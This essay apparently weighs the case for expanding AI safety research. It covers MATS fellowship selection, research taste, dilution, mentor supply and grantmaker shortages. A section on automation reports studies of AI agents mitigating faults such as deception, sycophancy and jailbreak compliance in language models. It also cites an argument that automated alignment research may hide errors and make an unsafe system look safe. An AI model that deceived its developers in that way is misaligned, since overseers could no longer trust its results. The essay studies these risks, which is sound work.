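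Kidd said he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants and that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. He also cited its falling acceptance rate. But under Habryka's theory, the rate would also fall, as more and more people try to get in. The rate cannot show whether MATS admits the right people, and Kidd and Habryka disagree about whether the quality of fellows has risen or fallen.

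Another commenter pointed out that filtering takes up skilled people's time, and that a stricter filter loses more good candidates. Someone more sympathetic to growth noted that investment banks and trading firms sift huge numbers of ambitious applicants and seem to manage, but conceded that feedback in AI safety is often much worse. A trading firm soon learns whether a recruit makes money, whereas a safety organisation may never learn whether a researcher chose a problem that mattered. Later selection therefore addresses worries about coding ability, which people can test, but does little to address worries about judgement.

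### 5. AI companies grow whatever safety groups do

In 2022 an influential memo argued against mass recruitment into AI safety because it would dilute the field. Kidd points out that the leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Although he does not think their growth is good for the world, he thinks it is bad for safety talent to fall behind, because researchers are racing to reduce the resources needed to make each new generation of systems safe.

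By his own figures, safety research is falling far behind the companies. If the companies grew 2.5-fold a year and safety research 1.25-fold, the size of safety research relative to the companies would fall to an eighth of its present level within three years, and no plausible training programme could close that gap.

The gap is a better reason to expand testing and monitoring than to expand the search for new methods. Evaluators have to test each new model, so their workload grows with the industry, but researchers need to discover a sound training method only once, however large the companies become.

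A more serious objection is that safety programmes may supply AI companies with people for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. One commenter had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant whose career he most clearly changed became interested in AI safety and, within months, took a capabilities job at OpenAI. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

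Kidd estimates that about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. A commenter on Bergal's essay with access to MATS career data reported eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. Both figures can be correct if most of the alumni who work on capabilities do so at other companies.

Another commenter on that essay argued that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable. In his invented example, the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The calculation leaves out any effect the 500 extra capabilities researchers have on when dangerous systems arrive. It also assumes safety work and capabilities work are separate, although RLHF, a safety technique, also made chatbots far more useful and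 easier to sell.

### 6. More people will find more ideas

Kidd thinks the field should expand even if good ideas are scarce. He would pay for contests, incubators that develop new agendas, and outreach, since most clever people work on something else. Hobbhahn argued that a few people may produce most of the valuable work, but nobody can reliably predict who they will be, so it makes sense to give more people a chance. He added that anyone could cite the importance of the top few to defend the field's current size, whatever it was.

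The usual ways of starting organisations may not lead people to new ideas. A commenter on Kidd's essay observed that incubators, pitches and calls for proposals all encourage founders to ask others what the field needs. If everyone has overlooked a problem, their answers will not reveal it. The commenter predicted that this approach would lead to a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability laboratory.

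Kidd replied that many funders and founders have long lists of projects they want someone to take on, and that feedback on pitches can expose blind spots. The lists may well include useful work, but funders already have those ideas. He also reports that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something. This is good evidence that fellowships can produce founders, though an alumnus can found an organisation without starting a new research direction.

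### Twenty directions or four

If each of *n* independent research directions has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For twenty directions with a 5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the field as a whole will probably succeed even though nearly all of the directions will fail. With forty such directions, the chance of at least one success rises to 87%.

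Now suppose the twenty organisations share only four directions, with five organisations on each. If each direction succeeds or fails as a whole, regardless of who works on it, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, even though the field employs just as many people. Doubling the number of organisations on those four directions would not change that chance.

This version understates the crowded field's chances, because a second team can succeed where the first made mistakes. Suppose that each direction has a 10% chance of being sound, and that a team on a sound direction has a 50% chance of making it work. A lone team still succeeds 5% of the time. Five teams on each of four directions give the field a 33% chance, but adding teams to those directions could never raise it above 34%, the chance that at least one of the four is sound. One more team on an existing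 direction would add about 0.1 percentage points, while a team on a fifth direction with the same odds would add 3.3.

Twenty research directions with different names may still fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for safeguards that developers combine to protect against one catastrophe. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, so combining them is no better than using one.

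They compared seven alignment techniques, including RLHF and debate, with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, although they found notable differences. The analysis is theoretical and depends on which techniques and conditions they chose, so it can't be used to estimate a number for the formula. Shared weaknesses could still have a large effect. Suppose all twenty directions rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, and each direction has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true. The field's chance of at least one success is then 44%, and adding more directions that rely on the same assumption could never raise it above 50%.

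Dung and Mai recommend often prioritising techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even over techniques that fail less often. A funder could therefore choose an unusual proposal with a low chance of success over one that is more likely to succeed but resembles the rest of the portfolio.

The calculation also leaves out the harm that failed directions can do. Venture capitalists can afford many failures because they cannot lose more than they invest. One commenter on Kidd's essay objected that there is no such limit on the damage a safety organisation can do if it goes wrong, for instance by speeding up dangerous development. If each of twenty independent organisations had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. Kidd thinks most safety start-ups would struggle to do that much damage when the whole economy is already pushing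 AI forward, except for any that become another leading AI company.

Research directions can also fail together if they depend on one funder. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that the foundation has admitted that AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in its hands and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. If the same few grantmakers choose all twenty directions, a mistake in their shared view of the problem could affect every one.

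Kidd expects a larger field to be more varied if programmes deliberately choose mentors who disagree with one another, as he says MATS does. Another commenter expects founders to choose similar directions, because they get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and San Francisco Bay Area social circles, whose views overlap. If that commenter is right, most of the new money will fund more teams on directions that already have several.

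## Research taste and the dilution of quality

Research taste, the field's term for skill at choosing what to work on, partly determines whether new teams crowd into existing directions or open better ones. Based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS described taste as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. An earlier MATS definition included knowing which assumptions to test, how to weigh risks such as speeding up AI capabilities, and when to abandon a line of research.

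In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda uses "research taste" more broadly, applying it to every project decision without an obvious right answer, such as whether an odd result deserves more attention or whether an experiment can distinguish between two explanations. Researchers may find out within hours or days whether an experiment worked, but can wait months or years to learn whether they chose a good problem. Nanda therefore expects judgement about experiments to improve much sooner than judgement about directions. He also warns that people generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are right.

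Technical skill is different from research taste. MATS had many applicants take CodeSignal, a standard programming test. High scorers were more likely to get in, but across three cohorts the scores had almost no correlation with the ratings mentors later gave (MATS, 2026). This may be partly because most people who got in could already program well, so they differed little in programming skill. In the summer 2026 round, 393 applicants who had passed earlier screening also took a test of taste, in which they assessed an imaginary research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, their results had a correlation of only 0.03 with the composite score for research skills, technical execution and soft skills.

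Research taste is distinct from speed. A fast researcher can run ten experiments in the time a slow one runs two, and still learn nothing if none of the ten bears on the question. Speed helps people acquire taste, because they see more ideas succeed or fail. But when a mentor chooses the questions, a fast researcher can look good without having taste. Employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

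Taste is hardest to separate from agreement with senior people. Nanda advises newcomers to predict their mentor's answer before asking a question, then study any difference. This is probably the quickest way to learn, but a student who does it well will also learn the mentor's mistakes. MATS's test of taste has a similar weakness, because MATS judged it by how well it predicted which applicants mentors would rank. When an applicant whom mentors ranked was compared with one they did not, the ranked applicant scored higher on the test about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the test identifies applicants mentors want.

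### Why taste is hard to measure

In a mature science, one could judge researchers' taste by checking whether the directions they backed twenty years ago worked out. No AI safety direction is known to work on systems much more capable than people, so nobody can check the most important judgement, which is which directions will. Someone who bet on sparse autoencoders in early 2024 would have seemed to have excellent taste at the time, but less so a year later, after the comparisons with linear probes, and another result could change that assessment again.

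Track records would be weak evidence of research taste even if every outcome were known. Suppose an ordinary researcher's chosen directions succeed 5% of the time, an exceptional researcher's succeed 10% of the time, and each tries five directions in a career. About 23% of ordinary researchers would then have at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 41% of exceptional ones (1 − 0.9⁵), so most exceptional researchers would retire without one.

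The field judges quality by papers, citations, mentors' ratings and job offers, which mostly reflect what other researchers think. MATS chooses people through what it calls a "chain of trust": advisers select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often select the projects. This is sensible for an organisation whose staff can't be experts in every branch of the field. But if the advisers share a mistaken view of what will work, the mentors and scholars may have been chosen for sharing it.

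Judgement about smaller questions is easier to score than judgement about research directions. Nanda recommends that researchers write down what they expect an experiment to show and count how often they are right. He thinks improving at one part of taste often helps with the others. If so, these scores would also be some evidence of how well a person chooses directions, though nobody can yet check how strong that evidence is.

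### Three meanings of dilution

People who say that growth will dilute AI safety may mean that the average quality of work will fall, that the field will achieve less in total, or that it will produce fewer outstanding results. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose 100 researchers each produce 10 units of value a year, and 100 newcomers join who each produce 5. The average falls from 10 to 7.5, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Someone who judged the field by its typical paper would see a decline, although nobody's work had got worse.

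Newcomers also take time and attention from the people already there. If each newcomer reduces what those people produce by *c*, the total becomes 1,000 + 100 × (5 − *c*), which is below 1,000 only if *c* is more than 5.

| Cost of each newcomer | Incumbents' output | Newcomers' output | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
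| 6 | 400 | 500 | 900 | 4.5 |

Adding researchers can raise a field's total output while reducing the number of outstanding results. Suppose a field has 100 incumbents, each with a 2% chance of an outstanding result in a year, so it can expect two a year. It then adds 100 newcomers, each with a 0.5% chance, who take up 30% of the incumbents' working time. If the incumbents' chances fall in proportion, the field can expect 1.4 outstanding results from them and 0.5 from the newcomers, or 1.9 in all, even though total output is 20% higher. If AI safety depends on a few breakthroughs, the extra output would not make up for the loss.

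A very small change in the assumptions would reverse the conclusion. The field would break even if each newcomer had a 0.6% chance instead of 0.5%, and nobody can measure such a small difference. A MATS staff member found it plausible that the best one to five scholars in a cohort account for most of its impact. That is a reason to protect the time of the best people already in the field, but it also supports Hobbhahn's case for giving more newcomers a chance.

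The example also covers only one year. If helping each newcomer reduces the incumbents' output by 6, the total falls by 100 in the first year. If the newcomers then need no more help and work as well as the incumbents, the field produces 2,000 a year and makes up the loss in about five weeks. A fellowship can therefore be worthwhile even if helping the fellows displaces more research than they produce during it. Whether it is depends on how many of them go on to do good independent work and whether they have time to do it before dangerous systems arrive.

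### How newcomers could cost more than they add

The easiest loss to estimate is the time mentors spend on supervision. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, scholars reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three, or 5–7.5% of a 40-hour week. If a mentor's work is worth 10 units a year, the hours spent on each scholar would be worth 0.5 to 0.75, far less than the 5 a newcomer adds. But mentors are often among the field's best researchers. If a mentor's work is worth 100, the same hours are worth 5 to 7.5, at least as much as the newcomer adds. This estimate excludes the time mentors spend choosing scholars, but also any benefit to the mentors' own projects, which some mentors reported.

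Growth can also weaken peer review, though this is less visible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe how the growth of machine-learning conferences has made it harder to match papers with qualified reviewers. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The experiments did not measure how much of this inconsistency came from growth, but they do show that publication is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Standards in a growing field could therefore slip without anyone noticing.

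A hiring mistake does more harm when supervisors are scarce, because someone has to manage the person who is struggling. The employers whom MATS interviewed therefore hire very cautiously. They prefer people who have worked with somebody they trust, and give little weight to ordinary academic references, which tend to praise every student highly. This avoids some bad hires but shuts out good candidates whom no insider knows. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research than a fellowship.

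Each newcomer to a crowded forum takes time from many readers. In the worked example, a newcomer reaches the break-even figure of 5 by taking up 12 minutes a week of every incumbent's time. With 100 newcomers, each incumbent would have to spend 20 hours a week reading their work, which nobody would do. Busy researchers instead read the authors they already know, which protects their own output but risks missing a newcomer's best idea. Crowding is therefore more likely to reduce the number of outstanding results than the total number of results.

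Lower standards may do the most lasting damage because later entrants copy them. Nanda says new researchers often assume that everything in a published paper is there for a good reason, when even great papers contain shoddy parts. A student who learned from early work on sparse autoencoders could have concluded that a few striking examples were enough, without comparing the method with a simple baseline. Some of today's fellows will supervise the next ones, so such habits can persist after growth slows. Good habits can spread the same way, and the later comparisons with linear probes gave newcomers a better example.

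### What MATS knows about its fellows

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It also reports more than 215 research publications in the past four years, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. It is unclear how much MATS contributed to these outcomes, because there is no comparison group. Among the scholars of winter 2023–24, 24% said they might otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they might have done it with another mentor.

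A 2025 survey of alumni gives more positive results. In every cohort that MATS analysed, between 83% and 100% of respondents reported a connection with an AI safety organisation. The analysis covers only 106 people, all of whom chose to take part, and those whose careers went well were probably more likely to answer. MATS treats the results as an upper bound. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellowship therefore improves people's standing as well as their work, and we can't distinguish the two effects from job outcomes alone.

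The most direct evidence on dilution comes from mentors' ratings of fellows, which show no sign of decline. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating in four successive main cohorts was 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10, and the share of fellows who scored at least 8 was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. Publication rates appear to fall steeply, from 62% in the first of these cohorts to 14% in the last, but the latest fellows had only had about six months to publish.

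Mentors' ratings would probably reveal a sharp fall in fellows' ability but could easily miss a gradual fall in their research taste. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these scores, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* Mentors also change from one cohort to the next and may compare fellows with each other instead of with a fixed standard. A mentor who has chosen a poor direction could also honestly give top marks to a fellow who pursues it well.

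Other measures of quality do not settle the matter, because they barely agree with each other. Reviewers grade the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and that the correlation with later publication was close to zero. The grades may measure something that mentors and conferences overlook, such as whether the work would reduce risk, or they may be mostly noise.

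Selection has similar limits. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* argues that an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and calls fine ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". Kidd's reply that later filters can deal with dilution is therefore most convincing for clearly weak candidates. The filters help much less in finding the few people who might do the most important work.

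### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS divides researchers and support staff into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and develop established agendas. Connectors create new agendas, or even new paradigms. Amplifiers help other people's work by managing projects, supporting researchers or turning technical findings into policy.

According to the MATS interviews, technical employers now mostly want Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers is growing. Most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution over the next two to five years. A MATS staff member said that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. AI companies still hire Iterators, but increasingly look for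 ones with exceptional taste.

These are impressions from 23 conversations, and employers can be wrong about what they will need. A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

If the employers are right, training programmes have a timing problem. Mentors usually select fellows for their own streams and shape what they work on, so fellows get plenty of practice at execution and less at choosing a direction. That suits today's jobs, but feedback on a choice of direction can take years, so anyone who is to be a good Connector in two years should be making such choices now. If the field grows mainly by adding Iterators, execution, their most marketable skill, may lose much of its market value before they have learned the scarcer skill of choosing a direction.

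### Does automation make taste scarcer?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers, although both relied mainly on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, using the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

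(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method got zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for each of ten faults, the AI agents' leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each developing an idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents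 closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

The contest was uneven because the human researchers had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which is more troubling than the contest result for anyone who thinks human taste will remain essential.

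The agents succeeded without trying a wide range of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from the existing literature, and the variety of ideas was unrelated to the scores. When each attempt takes few resources and gets a reliable score, persistence can replace much of the judgement needed to choose a method. People still chose the faults, built the benchmarks and decided what would count as success. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title is more accurate.

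Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without a score to optimise. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about language model personas and the other about detecting when data have changed in kind. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions reviewed the results and gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

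The two agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they then made poor decisions. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had enough taste to find reasonable questions, but not enough to tell when an idea deserved another attempt or a project needed a fresh start.

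Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach. A run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failings. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may not have these weaknesses.

The two results are compatible. Automation has made taste less important for problems whose answers can be scored reliably, but taste still matters where someone has to define the problem or judge the answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research is of the second kind, and that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system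 was safe.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues share Kidd's view that the field is short of people, not directions. If they are right, agents that carry out experiments would relieve the bottleneck. But somebody still has to choose among the directions, and the agents' experiments help with that choice only if the results bear on much more capable systems.

Automation also changes the calculation in the worked example. A newcomer with capable agents can produce many more papers, which experienced people have to judge. Kirgis and colleagues needed expert reviewers to spend days on the agents' papers. Employers told MATS that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, but junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The time experienced people spend on a newcomer's work could therefore grow faster than the newcomer's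 output.

Programmes will find it harder to select for taste as well. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on its test of taste, and they scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the highest-rated group's 64.4. The group is small, but its scores suggest that AI tools can already help someone write a good assessment of a research direction. The agents in Kirgis's study still made bad choices when they had six days and a real project, so programmes may have to watch people make decisions over months to learn whether they have taste.

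It is unclear whether newcomers will acquire research taste more slowly when agents run their experiments. They could see many more ideas succeed or fail in a year, which should help, but they could also miss the close contact with failed experiments that taught earlier researchers. In that case, they would need more guidance from people who have that experience.

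## How the supply of mentors limits growth

The field can train newcomers only as fast as it finds experienced people to guide them. Mentor capacity is the number of newcomers experienced researchers can supervise without the quality of supervision falling. Funding increases this capacity slowly, because newcomers usually need years to become mentors themselves.

### What mentors do each week

The summer 2026 MATS programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest group so far. Mentors start work before the fellows do, reading applications and devising projects. In one shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in the opening days. Fellows try some of these projects for about a week, and from the second week each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions.

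Fellows then meet their mentor every week. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour, though one of its research managers wrote in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the default was 30 minutes. One mentor in AI control uses the hour to go through the fellow's research log, and answers written questions within about two days. A mentor in agent foundations meets each fellow alone for an hour and holds a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, some fellows get two or three hours a week with their mentor and spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers.

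A lecturer can teach a thousand people with the same effort as ten, but a mentor has to understand each project well enough to notice what the fellow has missed, such as a bug that looks like a discovery. Teaching the fellow to notice these things takes longer than pointing them out. Arthur Conmy, who mentors interpretability fellows, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to work fast. Steering may produce a better paper, but it gives the fellow less practice at making decisions.

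A mentor's commitment can also continue after the fellowship ends. MATS offers extensions of six to twelve months with continued mentoring, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied. If a mentor took four fellows a year and all of them stayed for another twelve months, the mentor would have about five at any time. At the median of two hours a week per fellow, supervising them would take a quarter of a 40-hour week. A mentor could supervise more people by giving up research, but would probably lose touch with the work that makes their advice useful.

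### Employers with money but too few supervisors

The 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025 suggest that employers face the same limit. Technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, even where they had the money to hire. Growing too quickly risked overwhelming the few supervisors they had. Employers therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute at once.

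The shortage of mentors is harder to end if every employer wants people whom somebody else has trained, because few newcomers then get the experience they need to supervise others. Fellowships help somewhat because they let an employer watch a candidate for months, but they take up the same senior people's time.

Some large, well-established organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal headcount rules. At the leading AI companies, the engineers who build safety measures into products need years of industry experience, and the companies mostly recruit them from their existing staff. More research mentors would do little to increase hiring in either case. Governance work has a different shortage, since many technically strong candidates do not know how government works and can learn much of it only from people inside government.

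MATS calls the study a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative analysis. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and only a few interviews concerned governance. MATS does not say how many of the 23 raised the shortage of supervisors, or how many newcomers a senior researcher can take before quality falls. The report also asked for donations, but the finding is unlikely to be mere advertising, because it would suit a training programme better to report that employers could absorb everyone it trained.

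### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Kidd's figures for MATS may make mentors look more plentiful than they are. Applications from would-be mentors grow 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for applications from would-be fellows and 1.25-fold for the number of working researchers. After three years at those rates, MATS would have almost eleven times as many mentor applications, but the field would have only about twice as many working researchers.

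People who apply to be mentors may not do it well. MATS accepted only about a quarter of its mentor applicants for winter 2026. Either most of the applicants were unsuitable, or MATS's standard is too high and is causing part of the shortage. Nobody has published a test that would distinguish the two, such as a trial in which some of the rejected applicants mentor fellows.

A simple model shows how fast the supply could grow if all new mentors had to come from the pipeline. Suppose each mentor trains 4 fellows a year, 10% of them become mentors three years later, and no mentor ever leaves. Each mentor then produces 0.4 new mentors a year, after a delay. If *M*(*t*) is the number of mentors at time *t*, it grows at the rate

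d*M*/d*t* = 0.4 · *M*(*t* − 3).

The number on the right is *M*(*t* − 3), not *M*(*t*), because this year's new mentors trained under the smaller group of mentors who were working three years ago. In the long run the number of mentors grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), and putting this into the equation gives

*g* = 0.4 · e^(−3*g*).

The solution is *g* ≈ 0.21, or growth of about 24% a year. Without the delay, growth would be 49%, so waiting three years for each generation halves it.

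| Fellows per mentor per year | Share who become mentors | Years until they do | Yearly growth in mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 4 | 10% | 5 | 19% |
| 4 | 5% | 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 20% | 3 | 37% |
| 8 | 10% | 3 | 37% |
| 8 | 5% | 3 | 24% |

The last two rows matter most for a programme that wants to expand. Doubling the number of fellows per mentor raises growth to 37% if each fellow learns as much as before. But if the thinner supervision halves the share who become mentors, the programme trains twice as many people without the supply of mentors growing any faster. Growth in the starting case would fall to about 17% if 10% of mentors left each year.

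These inputs are illustrative, not measured. Four fellows a year is near the upper end of what MATS manages, since 120 fellows for 100 mentors comes to 3.6 a year if every mentor took part in all three cohorts. Nobody has published the share of fellows who become mentors. Universities offer a loose comparison. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (2024) put a PhD graduate's chance of getting a post leading to a permanent professorship at roughly 10–20% in the middle range of engineering disciplines, but that figure depends on how many posts universities create as well as how many graduates could fill them. The model's 24% is close to Kidd's 25% growth in working researchers only by a coincidence of the inputs, so the match doesn't confirm either figure.

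Funding would still grow faster than the number of mentors if the inputs changed substantially. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. If the field's budget doubled every year for three years, it would be eight times as large, while the number of mentors would be 1.9 times as large, leaving more than four times as much money per mentor. If 10% of fellows become mentors after a three-year delay, each mentor would have to train about 55 fellows a year for the number of mentors to double annually. Even if all four fellows that each mentor trains in a year became mentors, the number of mentors would grow by 86% a year.

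The model leaves out people who become mentors without passing through the pipeline, such as professors and senior engineers. If a field with 100 mentors recruited 100 experienced outsiders who could mentor at once, it would gain as many mentors as the pipeline produces in a little over three years. After that, growth would return to its old rate unless the recruiting continued. This makes the mathematicians whom Tsimerman's institute hopes to attract disproportionately valuable, provided they can judge safety problems as well as mathematical ones.

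### Attempts to stretch mentors' time

MATS has gone furthest in dividing the work of mentoring. Its research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly, and help with research strategy, project coordination and anything holding a project up. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, the mentor discusses only the research, and the manager handles everything else, from missed goals and quarrels to career plans and sleep. As the programme grows, MATS is adding a layer of senior managers who, according to the job advertisement *Senior Research Manager*, stop working directly with fellows and lead three or four other managers.

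Research managers probably save mentors time, though MATS has published no comparison of fellows with and without a manager. Mentors still have to judge the research, which is the part of the job that the fewest people can do. A manager can notice that a fellow has been stuck for two weeks, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the idea is worth another week. Managers are therefore likely to help most where mentors now spend much of their time on problems outside the research.

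Peer-led programmes try to do without established mentors. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, invites people with a project to lead a team of newcomers. The leads need not be well known, and the organisers argue that leading one clearly planned project is easier than mentoring in general. In one edition, 130 participants joined 26 projects, about five per team, on subjects from agent foundations to copyright litigation. This format can expand far more easily than one that needs a senior researcher for every one or two fellows.

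*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned from Arb Research, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, or about 7 to 13 people from an edition of 130. AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. At MATS's autumn 2026 rates, one fellow's stipend and computing allowance come to about $30,000 for ten weeks, before housing, meals and staff. This comparison overstates the camp's advantage because MATS fellows are further along and more of them go on to safety jobs. The assessment's independence is also limited. As Holton and Yagudin disclosed, Arb's directors had attended the camp and its organisers could comment on the report before publication, although Holton carried out the investigation independently.

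The camp has shown that people can start in the field without much of a senior researcher's time, but not that they can become mentors that way. If one in ten of its new researchers eventually became mentors, an edition of 130 participants would yield about one. Such programmes therefore suit people who want to find out whether research is for them, but whoever has to train the successful ones still faces the shortage of mentors. These programmes can also struggle to raise money. The camp's organisers once warned that it would probably close without new donations, although it survived.

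Universities already employ many people whose job includes supervision. In *Safety in numbers?* (2024), Jacobs, an academic biologist, asked how many PhD students one professor should have, after a colleague complained about professors with more than 20. Jacobs thought that number was exaggerated but agreed that some professors take on too many. The colleague mainly objected that big laboratories look productive and attract more money even when each member produces rather little. AI safety funders could make the same mistake if they judged mentors by the total output of their fellows.

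Big laboratories cope partly by letting postdocs, who have doctorates but only temporary posts, supervise students. In AI safety, recent fellows could similarly guide new ones. If they started after one year instead of three, the model's growth rate would rise from 24% to 35%. But after a year they would hardly know whether they had chosen good problems themselves, so they would be better suited to teaching experiments than research taste. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) instead recommended permanent staff scientists, who could train newcomers and take over administration from the head of the laboratory. They cost more than trainees, but they stay after a project ends, so the laboratory keeps what they have learnt.

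AI assistance could reduce the time mentors spend on debugging and routine questions, though no study seems to have measured this. It could also reduce the number of people they train. According to the MATS interviews, teams at leading AI companies are moving towards agents that build entire features. Senior researchers may soon find it quicker to give a small experiment to an agent than to a fellow. The research would still get done, but if mentors took two fellows a year instead of four, growth in the number of mentors would fall from 24% to 14%.

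### Grantmakers as a second limit

Someone also has to decide which people and projects to fund, and perhaps only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that a shortage of people to find and vet projects was delaying most of it. It expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When it hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. It had extended its application deadline because too few people applied, and said it often hired fewer people than planned.

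Grantmakers and research mentors are scarce for similar reasons. Coefficient Giving says recent graduates have done well as grantmakers, but that it can hire only a limited number of them without more experienced managers. One reader commented that the successful graduates it named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford, so it may be searching more narrowly than its appeal suggests.

A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the money needed to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and said the fund granted millions of dollars after temporary evaluators had spent a month or two looking into applicants. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that worked.

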